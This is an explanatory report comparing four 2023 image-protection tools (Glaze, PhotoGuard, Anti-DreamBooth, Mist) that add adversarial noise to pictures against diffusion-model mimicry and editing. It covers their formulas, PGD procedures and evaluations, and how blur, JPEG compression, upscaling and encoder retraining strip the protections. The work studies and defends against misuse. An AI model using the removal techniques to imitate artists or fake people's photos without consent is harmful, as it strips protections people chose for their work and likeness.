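# Glaze compared with Mist, PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth as protections against image generators

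## How image generators copy or edit a picture, and how added noise interferes

Glaze, PhotoGuard, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist are four research tools, all from 2023, that change the pixels of a picture so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. An artist or photographer runs the tool before putting the picture online. If somebody then trains an image generator on the picture, or uses a generator to edit it, the result is distorted or unrelated. The literature variously calls these changes cloaks, immunization or attacks. This report calls them *protections*, and uses *adversary* for anyone who trains on or edits a protected picture without consent.

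*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), published in February 2023, describes a tool from the University of Chicago that keeps generators from imitating an artist's style. The tool was released as a free application in March, and artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), from a group at MIT, also appeared in February. It introduced PhotoGuard, which aims to make it harder to alter other people's photographs with a text prompt. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the company laboratory VinAI Research, followed in March and aims to counter generators that learn a person's face from a few photographs. In May, *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) presented a protection for paintings, meant to work against both training and editing.

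*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of noise against face recognition three years before these tools. The problem Fawkes had also applies to its successors.

### Encoder, denoiser, decoder

All four tools target latent diffusion models, a type of image generator that includes the open-source Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design.

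A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Earlier models did this directly on pixels, and training a strong one could take 150 to 1,000 GPU-days, much of it spent on detail that nobody can see. Rombach and colleagues compress the picture first. An *encoder* $\mathcal{E}$ turns a picture $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers, the code $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$. The *denoiser* works only on codes, and a *decoder* expands the finished code back into a picture. At a compression factor of 8, one of the settings they tried, a picture 512 pixels on a side becomes a grid 64 cells on a side. They train the encoder and decoder together, once, and can then reuse the pair with many different denoisers. This reuse also helps a defender, since noise that distorts one encoder's codes should interfere with every generator that shares the encoder.

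To train the denoiser, one encodes a picture, picks a random step $t$, and mixes in as much random noise $\epsilon$ as belongs to that step. The result is a noisy code $z_t$. The denoiser receives $z_t$, the step number and a caption $c$, and it outputs a guess at the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that guess:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2\right]$$

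Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, $\theta$ stands for its weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise samples and steps. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the average error is small. A model that can predict the noise can also remove it, so the generator starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to remove some of it at each step while the text prompt steers the result, and decodes what remains into a picture. Salman and colleagues used 100 steps.

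### Three ways to misuse a picture

The first misuse is *style mimicry*, which means generating new pictures in a particular artist's style without consent. For a famous artist, a prompt may be enough. "A painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" works because the training data of the big generators contain many of Rutkowski's paintings under that name, and adding noise to new work won't undo that. For less famous artists, the adversary *fine-tunes* an existing generator, which means training it a little further on a few pictures. According to Shan and colleagues, 20 pieces can be enough, and training takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. In their own tests, they used a captioning program to describe each artwork, added the artist's name to the caption, and trained for 3,000 steps. Including the name in a prompt then produces pictures in that style. A Reddit user had already fine-tuned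 a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and shared it publicly online.

The second misuse is fine-tuning on photographs of a person in order to generate that person. The usual method is DreamBooth, which Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, developed at Google. It needs three to five pictures of a subject, all with the same caption, such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare word that means next to nothing to the model. An ordinary word like "special" would bring its old meaning along, and a random string of characters tends to break up into letters that the model already associates with something. Training ties [V] to this one dog. The risk is that the word "dog" goes the same way and the model forgets how to draw any other. So DreamBooth first has the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs, and it trains on those as well:

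$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{pr})\|_2^2$$

The first term is the familiar loss on the subject's pictures. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the same loss on the generated pictures with the plain caption $c_{pr}$ ("a dog"). Training takes about five minutes on one data-centre GPU. Ruiz and colleagues tried the method on backpacks, stuffed animals, pets and similar subjects. With "person" in place of "dog", the same method produces fake photographs of anyone with a handful of pictures online, which worried Van Le and colleagues.

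Textual inversion is a lighter alternative that works for styles as well as objects. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) keep the generator's weights $\theta$ fixed and learn one new word from three to five pictures. The model represents a word as a list of numbers, so they search for the list that gives the lowest loss $L$ on those pictures. The likeness is usually worse than DreamBooth's. In a user study by the DreamBooth team, participants chose DreamBooth for likeness to the subject in 68% of answers and textual inversion in 22%.

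A defender against textual inversion can know in advance exactly which denoiser will process the protected picture. DreamBooth, however, uses the protected pictures to change the denoiser, so Van Le and colleagues have to compute noise that will disrupt a generator that does not exist yet.

The third misuse, editing one existing photograph with a prompt, requires no training. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) showed the basic method in *SDEdit*, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The rough layout of the original survives, and the model fills in the rest. With a latent diffusion model, the adversary encodes the photograph, adds noise to the code, denoises it under a prompt and decodes the result. A mask can keep part of the picture unchanged. Salman and colleagues take a photograph of two men watching tennis, mask the heads to preserve them, prompt for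 a wedding, and get a believable wedding photograph of the same two men.

| Misuse | Encoder | Denoiser | Decoder | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on an artist's work or a person's photographs (e.g. DreamBooth) | Encodes the training pictures | Learns from them | Needed only later, to generate | The denoiser's weights, often the text encoder's too |
| Textual inversion | Encodes the training pictures | Supplies the loss but stays fixed | Needed only later, to generate | One new word |
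| Editing | Encodes the photograph | Denoises its code under a prompt | Produces the edited picture | Nothing |

Every way of copying or editing a picture uses the encoder. Liang and Wu point out that most fine-tuning methods leave the encoder unchanged, probably because retraining it would shift the codes that the denoiser has learned to work with.

### Computing the noise

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, computed to make a neural network produce an error. Researchers first studied such changes in image classifiers, where an invisible change can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Computing the perturbation means adjusting the picture to cause the error while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures.

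The standard way to do this is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. The usual reference is Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*; Mądry is also one of the authors of PhotoGuard. It goes like this:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point very close to it.
2. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss.
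3. Work out, for every colour value of every pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. (This is the gradient.)
4. Move every value by one small, fixed step in the useful direction.
5. If a value has strayed too far from the original, put it back at the limit. (This is the projection.)
6. Go back to step 2, typically 50 to 200 times.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and projection $\Pi$:

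$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The plus sign raises a loss. To lower one, for instance the distance to some target, use a minus.

The limit in step 5 is the *perturbation budget*, which is 16/255 for PhotoGuard. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by at most 16. A red value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere between 84 and 116. Such small changes can still interfere with an edit because a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, and PGD adjusts all of them towards the same goal. Salman and colleagues found that random noise of the same strength, which is not aimed at any goal, left the edits almost unchanged.

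To test how well PGD finds the most damaging perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around a picture. The final losses were close together, and they conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for diffusion models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

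### What counts as a small change

A limit on how much each pixel can change is easy to enforce, but it only crudely reflects what people see. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give the example of blurring, which looks bad but changes pixel values only slightly. They showed people a patch of a picture with two distorted copies, asked which copy was closer to the original, and collected 484,000 answers. The internal activity of image-classifying networks predicted these answers far better than older formulas for image similarity did.

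Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), builds on that finding. *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, describes the computation for one common network. LPIPS runs both pictures through the network and records the activations at five layers. It scales the activations with learned weights and takes the differences between the two pictures. It then averages these differences over the picture and adds up the results from all five layers, so identical pictures score 0.

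Glaze limits its changes to a picture using LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look, while the other three tools cap the change to each pixel. Glaze can therefore change a few pixels a lot, as long as the LPIPS distance for the whole picture stays small. Its budget of 0.05 is a soft limit because Shan and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when the distance exceeds it, rather than enforcing it with a projection step. They run a general-purpose optimizer for 500 steps.

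Anti-DreamBooth also has a default budget of 0.05, but it limits the change to each pixel, while Glaze's 0.05 limits the LPIPS distance. Van Le and colleagues measured an LPIPS distance of 0.21 for pictures protected at Anti-DreamBooth's default setting, about four times Glaze's limit. The comparison is rough because they used photographs of faces rather than artworks.

### The common recipe, and who moves first

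The four tools work in similar ways. Each targets one or more parts of the generator, uses a loss to measure the damage, and optimizes the perturbation within a budget. Glaze targets the encoder, Anti-DreamBooth the denoiser, and Mist both, while PhotoGuard has one version for the encoder and another for the whole chain. Computing the gradient for this optimization requires a generator's weights, and Stable Diffusion's are public. If the adversary uses a different generator, the perturbation has to carry over to it, and Salman and colleagues say that no perturbation carries over perfectly.

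All four tools also assume a certain order of moves, which Fawkes helps illustrate. Fawkes adds noise to a person's photographs so that a face recognition model learns the wrong features from them and later misidentifies the person. The noise shifts each photograph's features towards those of a different person, while limiting visible change. Glaze uses almost the same formula, but its target is a restyled copy of the artwork instead of another person's photograph. Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users more than 95% of the time, and it had 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

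Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool of this kind can provide the protection claimed for it, because the defender has to act first. Once somebody has downloaded a protected picture, the defender can't change the noise in that copy, but the adversary can still choose how to defeat it, including with a method that did not exist when the picture went online.

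Radiya-Dixit and colleagues demonstrated two ways to exploit this. An adversary can run the public tool on other people's pictures and train a model to recognize faces despite the noise. An adversary can also wait for a better face recognition model. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and MagFace, a model released in March 2021, made it ineffective. By the researchers' argument, improving Fawkes would not help much, because the improved version protects only new photographs. The adversary still has the old ones, which remain useful because a face changes slowly.

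The argument applies almost unchanged to PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth, which also protect photographs of people. Artists are slightly better off: in the survey by Shan and colleagues, more than 81% said that their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles. Many artists are still concerned, though, and the Glaze team concedes that a future countermeasure could expose work that artists have already protected. Hönig, Rando and colleagues soon got past the existing style protections with off-the-shelf techniques such as image upscaling, as they report in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024).

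Salman and colleagues propose that the companies that build generators train each new model to react to earlier perturbations, so that a picture protected today stays protected. This could work in principle, but it requires developers to cooperate, and an adversary needs only one good generator from a developer that did not.

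## Glaze and PhotoGuard, February 2023: misleading the encoder

Glaze and the simpler of PhotoGuard's two methods do almost the same thing. Both look for a small perturbation $\delta$ that moves a picture's code towards the code of another picture, the target. PhotoGuard's target can be a plain gray image, while Glaze's is the same artwork redrawn in another style.

Salman and colleagues call their simpler method the *encoder attack*:

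$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{targ}\|_2^2$$

Here $z_{targ}$ is the target's code, and the condition under "min" is the per-pixel budget of 16/255. PGD runs for 200 steps of 2/255 each. The photograph still looks normal to a person, but its code is now close to that of a gray image, so the generator has little of the original left to edit.

Glaze's formula, with the same symbol for the encoder, is:

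$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{E}(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2+w\cdot\max(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\ 0)$$

$\Omega(x,T)$ is the artwork $x$ redrawn in the style $T$. The second term is Glaze's soft limit on visible change, with LPIPS budget $p$ and penalty weight $w$.

### How Glaze chooses a style

Shan and colleagues wanted to change an artwork's style in the code and leave everything else alone, but nobody knows which numbers in the code represent style. Style probably depends more on colour in impressionism and more on shape in cubism, and one artist's style can vary from piece to piece. They therefore have a generator redraw the artwork in another style while keeping its subject and layout, which avoids having to define style. The two versions then differ mainly in style, so a perturbation that moves the original's code towards that of the redrawn version concentrates its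 limited changes on style.

For a new user, Glaze works like this:

1. **Choose a target style.** Glaze starts from 1,119 candidates, which Shan and colleagues collected from WikiArt, a dataset of paintings, by searching for artists and genres. It averages the codes of a few pictures in each style, does the same for the user's own work, and measures how far apart the averages are. It keeps the candidates between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance and picks one of them at random.
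2. **Redraw the artwork.** Stable Diffusion can do this itself, so no separate program is necessary.
3. **Compute the perturbation.** Glaze minimizes the formula above, which takes 1.2 minutes per artwork on a Titan RTX graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel processor.

A target style too close to the artist's own would be useless. An untrained eye often can't tell Fauvism from Impressionism, for example, so an imitation that drifted from one to the other would still pass. A very distant style, however, would create too much visible noise, as *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Shan and colleagues also advise artists to use the same target for all their work, which gives the adversary's model one consistent wrong style to learn.

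The perturbation only has to move the code part of the way. A generator's output changes gradually as the codes change, so a partial shift produces a blend of two styles. Thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realist portrait, for example, would be enough to spoil the imitation.

### Does a gray target waste the budget?

Shan and colleagues argue that PhotoGuard cannot stop style mimicry. They reason that a face recognition model's code mostly needs to hold whatever identifies a person, while a generator has to rebuild the entire picture from its code. The generator's code therefore also holds objects, positions and colours, and shifting it by the same amount takes a larger perturbation. PhotoGuard's gray target requires changing all of these features at once, so much of a small perturbation budget is used on shapes and positions, which don't matter to someone copying a style.

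The Glaze paper also tests an adapted PhotoGuard, according to its appendix, though one passage names only Fawkes and LowKey, another tool against face recognition. All three tools used the same encoder and LPIPS limit as Glaze. Fawkes did best of the three, with artists rating its protection successful in 41.0% of cases. The text gives no separate number for PhotoGuard, so we know only that it did no better than Fawkes.

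The adapted version pushes the code towards zero, whereas Salman and colleagues' original pushes it towards the code of an actual picture. The appendix doesn't mention PhotoGuard's second method. So this was a test of PhotoGuard's general idea, on a task it was never meant for.

The Fawkes result is better evidence for the argument. The adapted Fawkes aims at a random artwork by a different artist, so its target differs from the original in content as well as style. Glaze changes only the style, and at the same budget it scored 93.3%. Part of that gap may be because random targets give the adversary's model no single wrong style to learn. The argument also did not settle the matter. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes how Mist, three months after Glaze, also moves the code towards a preset target picture to prevent style mimicry.

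None of this is a weakness when PhotoGuard is used for its intended purpose of protecting photographs from editing. Somebody who edits a photograph wants to keep part of its content, such as the faces of two men, so the perturbation should disrupt that content.

### PhotoGuard's diffusion attack

The encoder attack leaves the text prompt untouched. When Salman and colleagues protected a photograph of two men watching tennis and then prompted for a wedding, the generator still followed the prompt and produced two men in wedding suits, though the picture had visible flaws.

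Their second method, the *diffusion attack*, therefore works on the final picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f(x+\delta)-x_{targ}\|_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the whole generator, from encoder through denoising to decoder, and $x_{targ}$ is the intended output, such as a gray image or random noise. With this perturbation, the wedding suits disappeared as well.

The diffusion attack needs a lot of memory because computing the gradient means working backwards through every denoising step, and each step is a full run of the denoiser. Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a data-centre GPU with 40 GB. They therefore worked backwards through only a few steps, and report that the perturbations were still effective. The final picture also depends on the prompt, and the defender can't know what the adversary will type. The encoder attack avoids this problem because the encoder never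 receives the prompt.

The diffusion attack did clearly better than the encoder attack in the original tests, but later comparisons are less favorable to it. *SPIN* (2026), which proposes a rival protection, tested both on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. The encoder attack succeeded in 58% of cases and the diffusion attack in 66%, but the diffusion attack took about 37 times as long per picture. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports 6.5 GB of GPU memory per picture for the encoder attack and 30.8 GB for the diffusion attack. In that comparison, the encoder attack did better on four of six measures of how much the protection changed the edits. One possible reason is that encoders are easier to mislead than denoisers, an earlier finding that *DCT Shield* (2025) calls convincing. Because it needs much less time and memory, the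 encoder attack looks like the sensible choice for most users.

### What the artists judged

Shan and colleagues thought only artists could reliably judge whether a copy of a style succeeds, so they surveyed 1,156 artists recruited through professional networks. A group of 151 volunteers from that survey took a longer second one about harder cases.

For the tests, four working artists supplied 26 to 34 private pieces each. The researchers added 30 pieces by each of 195 historical artists from WikiArt and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 80% of each artist's pieces. Surveyed artists judged imitations of the four working artists and nine of the historical ones. They saw four originals next to four imitations and rated the protection on a five-point scale, where only "successful" and "very successful" counted as success.

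The share of ratings that called the protection successful rose from 4.6% without Glaze to 93.3% with Glaze at $p=0.05$. The raters were hardly neutral, since over 88% of the surveyed artists wanted to use Glaze on their own work, but goodwill alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 90 points.

An automatic check gave a similar result. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to sort the imitations into 40 genres. For 96.0% of imitations of Glazed work, the artist's real genre was not among CLIP's top three guesses. This check covers all 199 artists, but it cannot detect a change of style within a genre.

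Raising the budget to $p=0.2$ only increases the success rate to 96.1%, and the perturbation is then plainly visible. More than 92% of artists were willing to post their work with a perturbation of 0.05, and about a third would still do so at 0.2. Some explained that losing their style would be worse, and many already posted watermarked or low-resolution copies. The University of Chicago warns on its Glaze page that the changes are easier to see on art with flat colours.

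Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* that the effectiveness of the same protection at the same strength varies between artworks by much more than chance variation in the adversary's training would explain. An individual artist therefore can't read the 93.3% average as the odds for a particular painting.

Shan and colleagues also tried less convenient conditions:

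- When the artist computed the perturbation with a different encoder from the adversary's, the success rate stayed above 90.2%.
- On scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded pictures by an undisclosed method, it was above 92.1%.
- When artists could protect only a quarter of the pieces in the adversary's training set, it was 87.2%.

The last result matters most in practice because most artists already have unprotected work online. Over 40% of those surveyed expected to post enough new pieces within a year to increase their online total by more than 25%. If they protected all the new pieces, over 20% of their online work would be protected after a year, close to the 25% in the test.

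### Glaze against its own authors' countermeasures

The researchers then played the adversary themselves, with full knowledge of the algorithm and the encoder.

| What the adversary does | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|
| Adds random noise to the artworks, or compresses them as JPEGs, before training | above 87.4% |
| Does the same, then denoises or upscales the generated imitations | above 85.3% |
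| Retrains the encoder to give protected and original art the same code, then adapts the rest of the generator | above 88.7% |
| Trains a replacement encoder for the same purpose and leaves the rest alone | above 95.1% |

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated Fawkes by retraining the encoder. Shan and colleagues attribute the failure of that approach here to a difference in what the models produce. A face recognition model gives a yes-or-no kind of answer, which becomes right again once the perturbation is weak enough, whereas a generator has no such threshold, and whatever remains of the perturbation still shows in the picture.

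The Glaze paper also considers an adversary who generates 100 imitations and keeps the best. CLIP placed at least one of the 100 in the right genre only 4.3% of the time, and those images tended to be of lower quality. Filtering out protected pictures did not work well either. A detector trained on 20 originals found fewer than 53% of the Glazed pictures, and fewer than 65% of those it flagged were Glazed.

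However, artists also counted the protection as successful in these ratings when the imitation was just bad. A countermeasure that adds noise to the training pictures makes the model draw noisy pictures, with or without Glaze. The retrained encoder is the clearest case. As retraining went on, the imitations showed less and less of Glaze's target style, so the perturbation was losing its effect. But the success rate, after first falling, rose again because picture quality was collapsing.

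This is a fair way to count from an artist's point of view, since a bad imitation is not much of a threat. But it is a weak prediction of how Glaze would fare against a more careful adversary. In these tests, the countermeasures ruined the picture before they gave the adversary a usable style. A gentler countermeasure might still work, and later independent tests did find ways to remove the perturbation.

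Two attempts by outsiders to defeat Glaze in the first three months after its release seemed to fail. One used PEZ, a method that can imitate a style from a single picture, and the other repeatedly smoothed the Glazed pictures to remove the perturbation. Shan and colleagues show example pictures for both but give no ratings.

### PhotoGuard's sixty edits

PhotoGuard's evaluation is much smaller. Salman and colleagues made 60 edits of various pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the edits of protected pictures with those of the unprotected originals. Their main measure was FID, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two sets of pictures are. Identical sets score 0, and a higher score indicates better protection. They also report SSIM, an older formula for the similarity of two pictures, where 1 means identical and a lower score is better.

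| Added to the photograph | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The row for random noise is the baseline. Random noise barely affects the edits, yet their FID is 82.6, so an FID far above zero does not by itself mean that a protection works. FID tends to be high on sets as small as 60 pictures. Both attacks score well above the baseline. With the diffusion attack, the edits also matched their prompts less closely, as measured by CLIP.

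These numbers don't measure whether the edits failed, because an edit can differ a great deal from the one the adversary would otherwise have got and still be a convincing fake. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) makes the same criticism of the whole field's reliance on measures of visual distance. Salman and colleagues show examples of unrealistic results, but unlike the Glaze team, they didn't ask people to rate them.

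The set-up also favours the defender. Every edit starts from random noise set by a number called the seed. For each photograph, Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original and used the same seed on the protected version. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but a real adversary would try new seeds on the protected picture until one worked.

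More seriously, Salman and colleagues never tried to remove the perturbation, either in the original paper or in the version published that summer at the machine learning conference ICML. They acknowledge that cropping, rotating or filtering the picture might defeat it, and point to existing research on sturdier perturbations as the remedy. According to *DCT Shield*, JPEG compression alone typically removes this kind of protection. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) classes PhotoGuard's evidence as "white-box" (the defender knew the editing model), "static" (the adversary did not adapt) and "laboratory".

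### Who should keep the protection working

The Glaze team warned users on its website, on Twitter and by email that the protection might not last. It also said that Glaze helps established artists less. Their styles have settled and other people already have much of their work, so an adversary can train on the old pieces alone. For these artists, Shan and colleagues suggest opt-outs and removal requests at the sites that host their art. The team sees Glaze as a way to gain time until law and regulation catch up.

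Salman and colleagues want the developers of generators to take responsibility for protecting users' pictures. A developer would offer an online service that adds the perturbation to pictures, and would train new models to react to old perturbations. This trained-in reaction is a *backdoor*, which an outsider working against the developer would normally plant. Because the developer would plant it in this case, Salman and colleagues think that the objection by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues need not apply.

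That may be right for a developer's own models. But the paper does not test this or give a strong reason why a company would volunteer. The researchers themselves write that policy should "encourage—or compel" cooperation, and in MIT EECS's *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, Salman asks policymakers to consider making such protection mandatory. In the same article, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, one of Radiya-Dixit's co-authors, is more optimistic about the incentives and expects that the law might one day require it. He says, though, that making a perturbation that withstands later, better generators is still "a hard open problem". *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that the existing protections failed against some editing models.

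## Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, March to May 2023: disrupting the denoiser

Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, unlike Glaze and PhotoGuard's encoder attack, use the denoiser to calculate their perturbations. The denoiser is the part of the model that learns a style or a face during fine-tuning. Training makes its error $L$ small, so a defender can look for a perturbation that makes $L$ large.

The simplest version of this idea is AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues proposed in February 2023 in *Adversarial Example Does Good*. AdvDM aims to give a protected picture a low probability under the diffusion model, so that the model fails to learn its features. That probability can't be computed directly, but the training loss gives a bound on it, so AdvDM raises the loss instead, although this doesn't guarantee a lower probability. At each PGD step, it draws a random denoising step and fresh noise, then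 changes the pixels to increase the resulting loss. It takes 40 steps within a budget of 8/255. In a test with textual inversion on photographs of aeroplanes, FID rose from 39 to 170.

AdvDM treats the denoiser's weights as fixed. That is correct for textual inversion, but DreamBooth changes them.

### A model that changes as it learns

Write $L(\theta,x)$ for the error of a denoiser with weights $\theta$ on picture $x$, and $L_{db}$ for the DreamBooth training loss. Van Le and colleagues want to solve:

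$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(\theta^*,x_i)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_{db}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

Every $\delta_i$ must stay within the per-pixel budget. The right-hand part describes the adversary, who trains on the protected pictures and ends up with weights $\theta^*$. The left-hand part describes the defender, who wants those weights to do badly on the person's real pictures. This is a two-level optimization because any change to the perturbation changes what the adversary's model learns, which changes the best perturbation. Computing an exact gradient would require going back through all of the adversary's training, about 1,000 steps. *MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this would not fit in the memory of most machines.

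Van Le and colleagues therefore use a *surrogate*, a model that the defender trains to stand in for the adversary's. They do this in two ways.

The first is *fully-trained surrogate model guidance*, or FSMG. The defender trains a surrogate model with DreamBooth on a few clean pictures of the person, freezes it, and uses 100 PGD steps to raise its loss on the pictures that need protection. This takes two minutes on a data-centre GPU. The method's weakness is that the adversary's model trains only on protected pictures, which were not in the surrogate's training data.

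The second, *alternating surrogate and perturbation learning* or ASPL, goes like this:

1. Copy the current surrogate and fine-tune the copy briefly on clean pictures of the person.
2. Use PGD to raise the copy's loss on the pictures that need protection.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate itself, not the copy, on the newly perturbed pictures.
4. Go back to step 1, for 50 rounds in all.

ASPL takes five minutes. Liu and colleagues object to step 1 because the clean pictures make the copy less like what an adversary would have. Their objection seems fair, but defences of this type still largely rely on the framework, according to *Fragile by Design* (2025).

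FSMG and ASPL also depart from the formula by raising the loss on the protected pictures, rather than the loss on the original pictures after training. Because training is meant to lower the loss on the protected pictures, it is not obvious why this should spoil the adversary's results. Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, suggest that the model does lower that loss by learning to compensate for the error the perturbation causes, and that this compensation then appears as a flaw in everything the model generates.

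If that is right, perturbations that all cause the same error should work better than ones that cause different errors. Van Le and colleagues similarly worried that the effects of different perturbations might cancel out. They built targeted variants of FSMG and ASPL, which pull the model's output for every picture towards one target, a photograph of somebody else. These variants barely worked. Choosing the least similar face didn't help, and neither did using Glaze's distance rule. The choice of target may have been the problem, since Zheng and colleagues later got a targeted method to work using a pattern from Mist as the target.

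### Tests on a hundred people

Van Le and colleagues used photographs of 50 people from each of two face datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ. Each person had four clean reference photographs, four to protect, and four for a later test. The researchers then ran DreamBooth on the protected photographs, as an attacker would, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generating 30 pictures per prompt.

They used two main measures. The first is how often a face detector finds no face in a generated picture. The second, the identity match, is the similarity between a generated face and the person's real photographs according to a face recognition network. It covers only pictures in which the detector found a face. These are the results for the prompt that the adversary also trained with, "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the rare word:

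| Protection | VGGFace2: no face found | VGGFace2: identity match | CelebA-HQ: no face found | CelebA-HQ: identity match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| FSMG | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| ASPL | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| ASPL with a target | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

ASPL clearly works on VGGFace2, but its effect is much weaker on CelebA-HQ, where the simpler FSMG does slightly better on both measures. The evidence for alternating therefore comes mostly from one dataset. Van Le and colleagues suspect that CelebA-HQ's photographs are too alike in pose and quality for their perturbations to have much combined effect. Doubling the budget to 0.10 raises the failure rate on CelebA-HQ to 0.73 but makes the perturbation much more visible. On VGGFace2, the same change raises the LPIPS distance from 0.21 to 0.40.

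In a user study, 40 participants looked at six generated pictures for each of the 50 people from VGGFace2, with and without ASPL. They counted how many were of good quality and how many showed the right person. With ASPL, the average number of good-quality pictures fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16. About one picture in five therefore still showed the person, usually in poor quality. Likeness probably matters more than quality to somebody who fears harassment, because a poor-quality fake can still do harm.

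ASPL still worked when the defender guessed the adversary's set-up slightly wrong. Perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked about as well against version 2.1, with a failure rate of 0.62 and an identity match of 0.31. When the adversary used a different rare word, the failure rate dropped to 0.34, but the identity match stayed low at 0.30. ASPL also reduced the identity match under textual inversion, from 0.50 to 0.12. The only evidence for Astria, a commercial service, is example pictures, which show heavy distortion.

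Clean photographs are a bigger problem. With the adversary's training set fixed at four pictures, the VGGFace2 results were:

| Protected | Clean | No face found | Identity match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Van Le and colleagues describe the defence as still effective when two photographs are protected and two are clean. Measured by identity match, however, the two clean photographs remove two thirds of the effect. With only a quarter of the set protected, almost no effect remains, whereas artists rated Glaze successful 87.2% of the time at that proportion, though the two measures are too different for a strict comparison. Anyone who already has unprotected photographs online faces this problem. Van Le and colleagues hope that social media sites will one day protect every picture,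 with lawmakers' support.

### Is Anti-DreamBooth robust to blur and compression?

Van Le and colleagues say that blurring or compressing the protected photographs "slightly weakens the defense", and that it shows reasonable robustness. Their own figures for VGGFace2 are hard to square with this:

| Processing before training | No face found | Identity match | Face quality (higher is better) | BRISQUE (lower is better) |
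|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPL, no processing | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 36.4 |
| ASPL, light blur (kernel size 3) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 42.1 |
| ASPL, heavy blur (kernel size 9) | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 40.7 |
| ASPL, JPEG at quality 70 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 37.0 |
| ASPL, JPEG at quality 30 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 32.6 |
| No protection, no processing | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 15.6 |

After heavy blur, the detector finds faces as often as it does without any protection, and the identity match is nearly back to normal. The quality measure designed for faces returns to 0.71, compared with 0.73 for unprotected photographs. The claim of robustness depends on the last column, BRISQUE, a general measure of image quality, which stays poor.

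There is also no control model trained on unprotected photographs with the same blur. Such a model would presumably produce blurry pictures too, so some of the bad BRISQUE score may come from the blur and not from Anti-DreamBooth.

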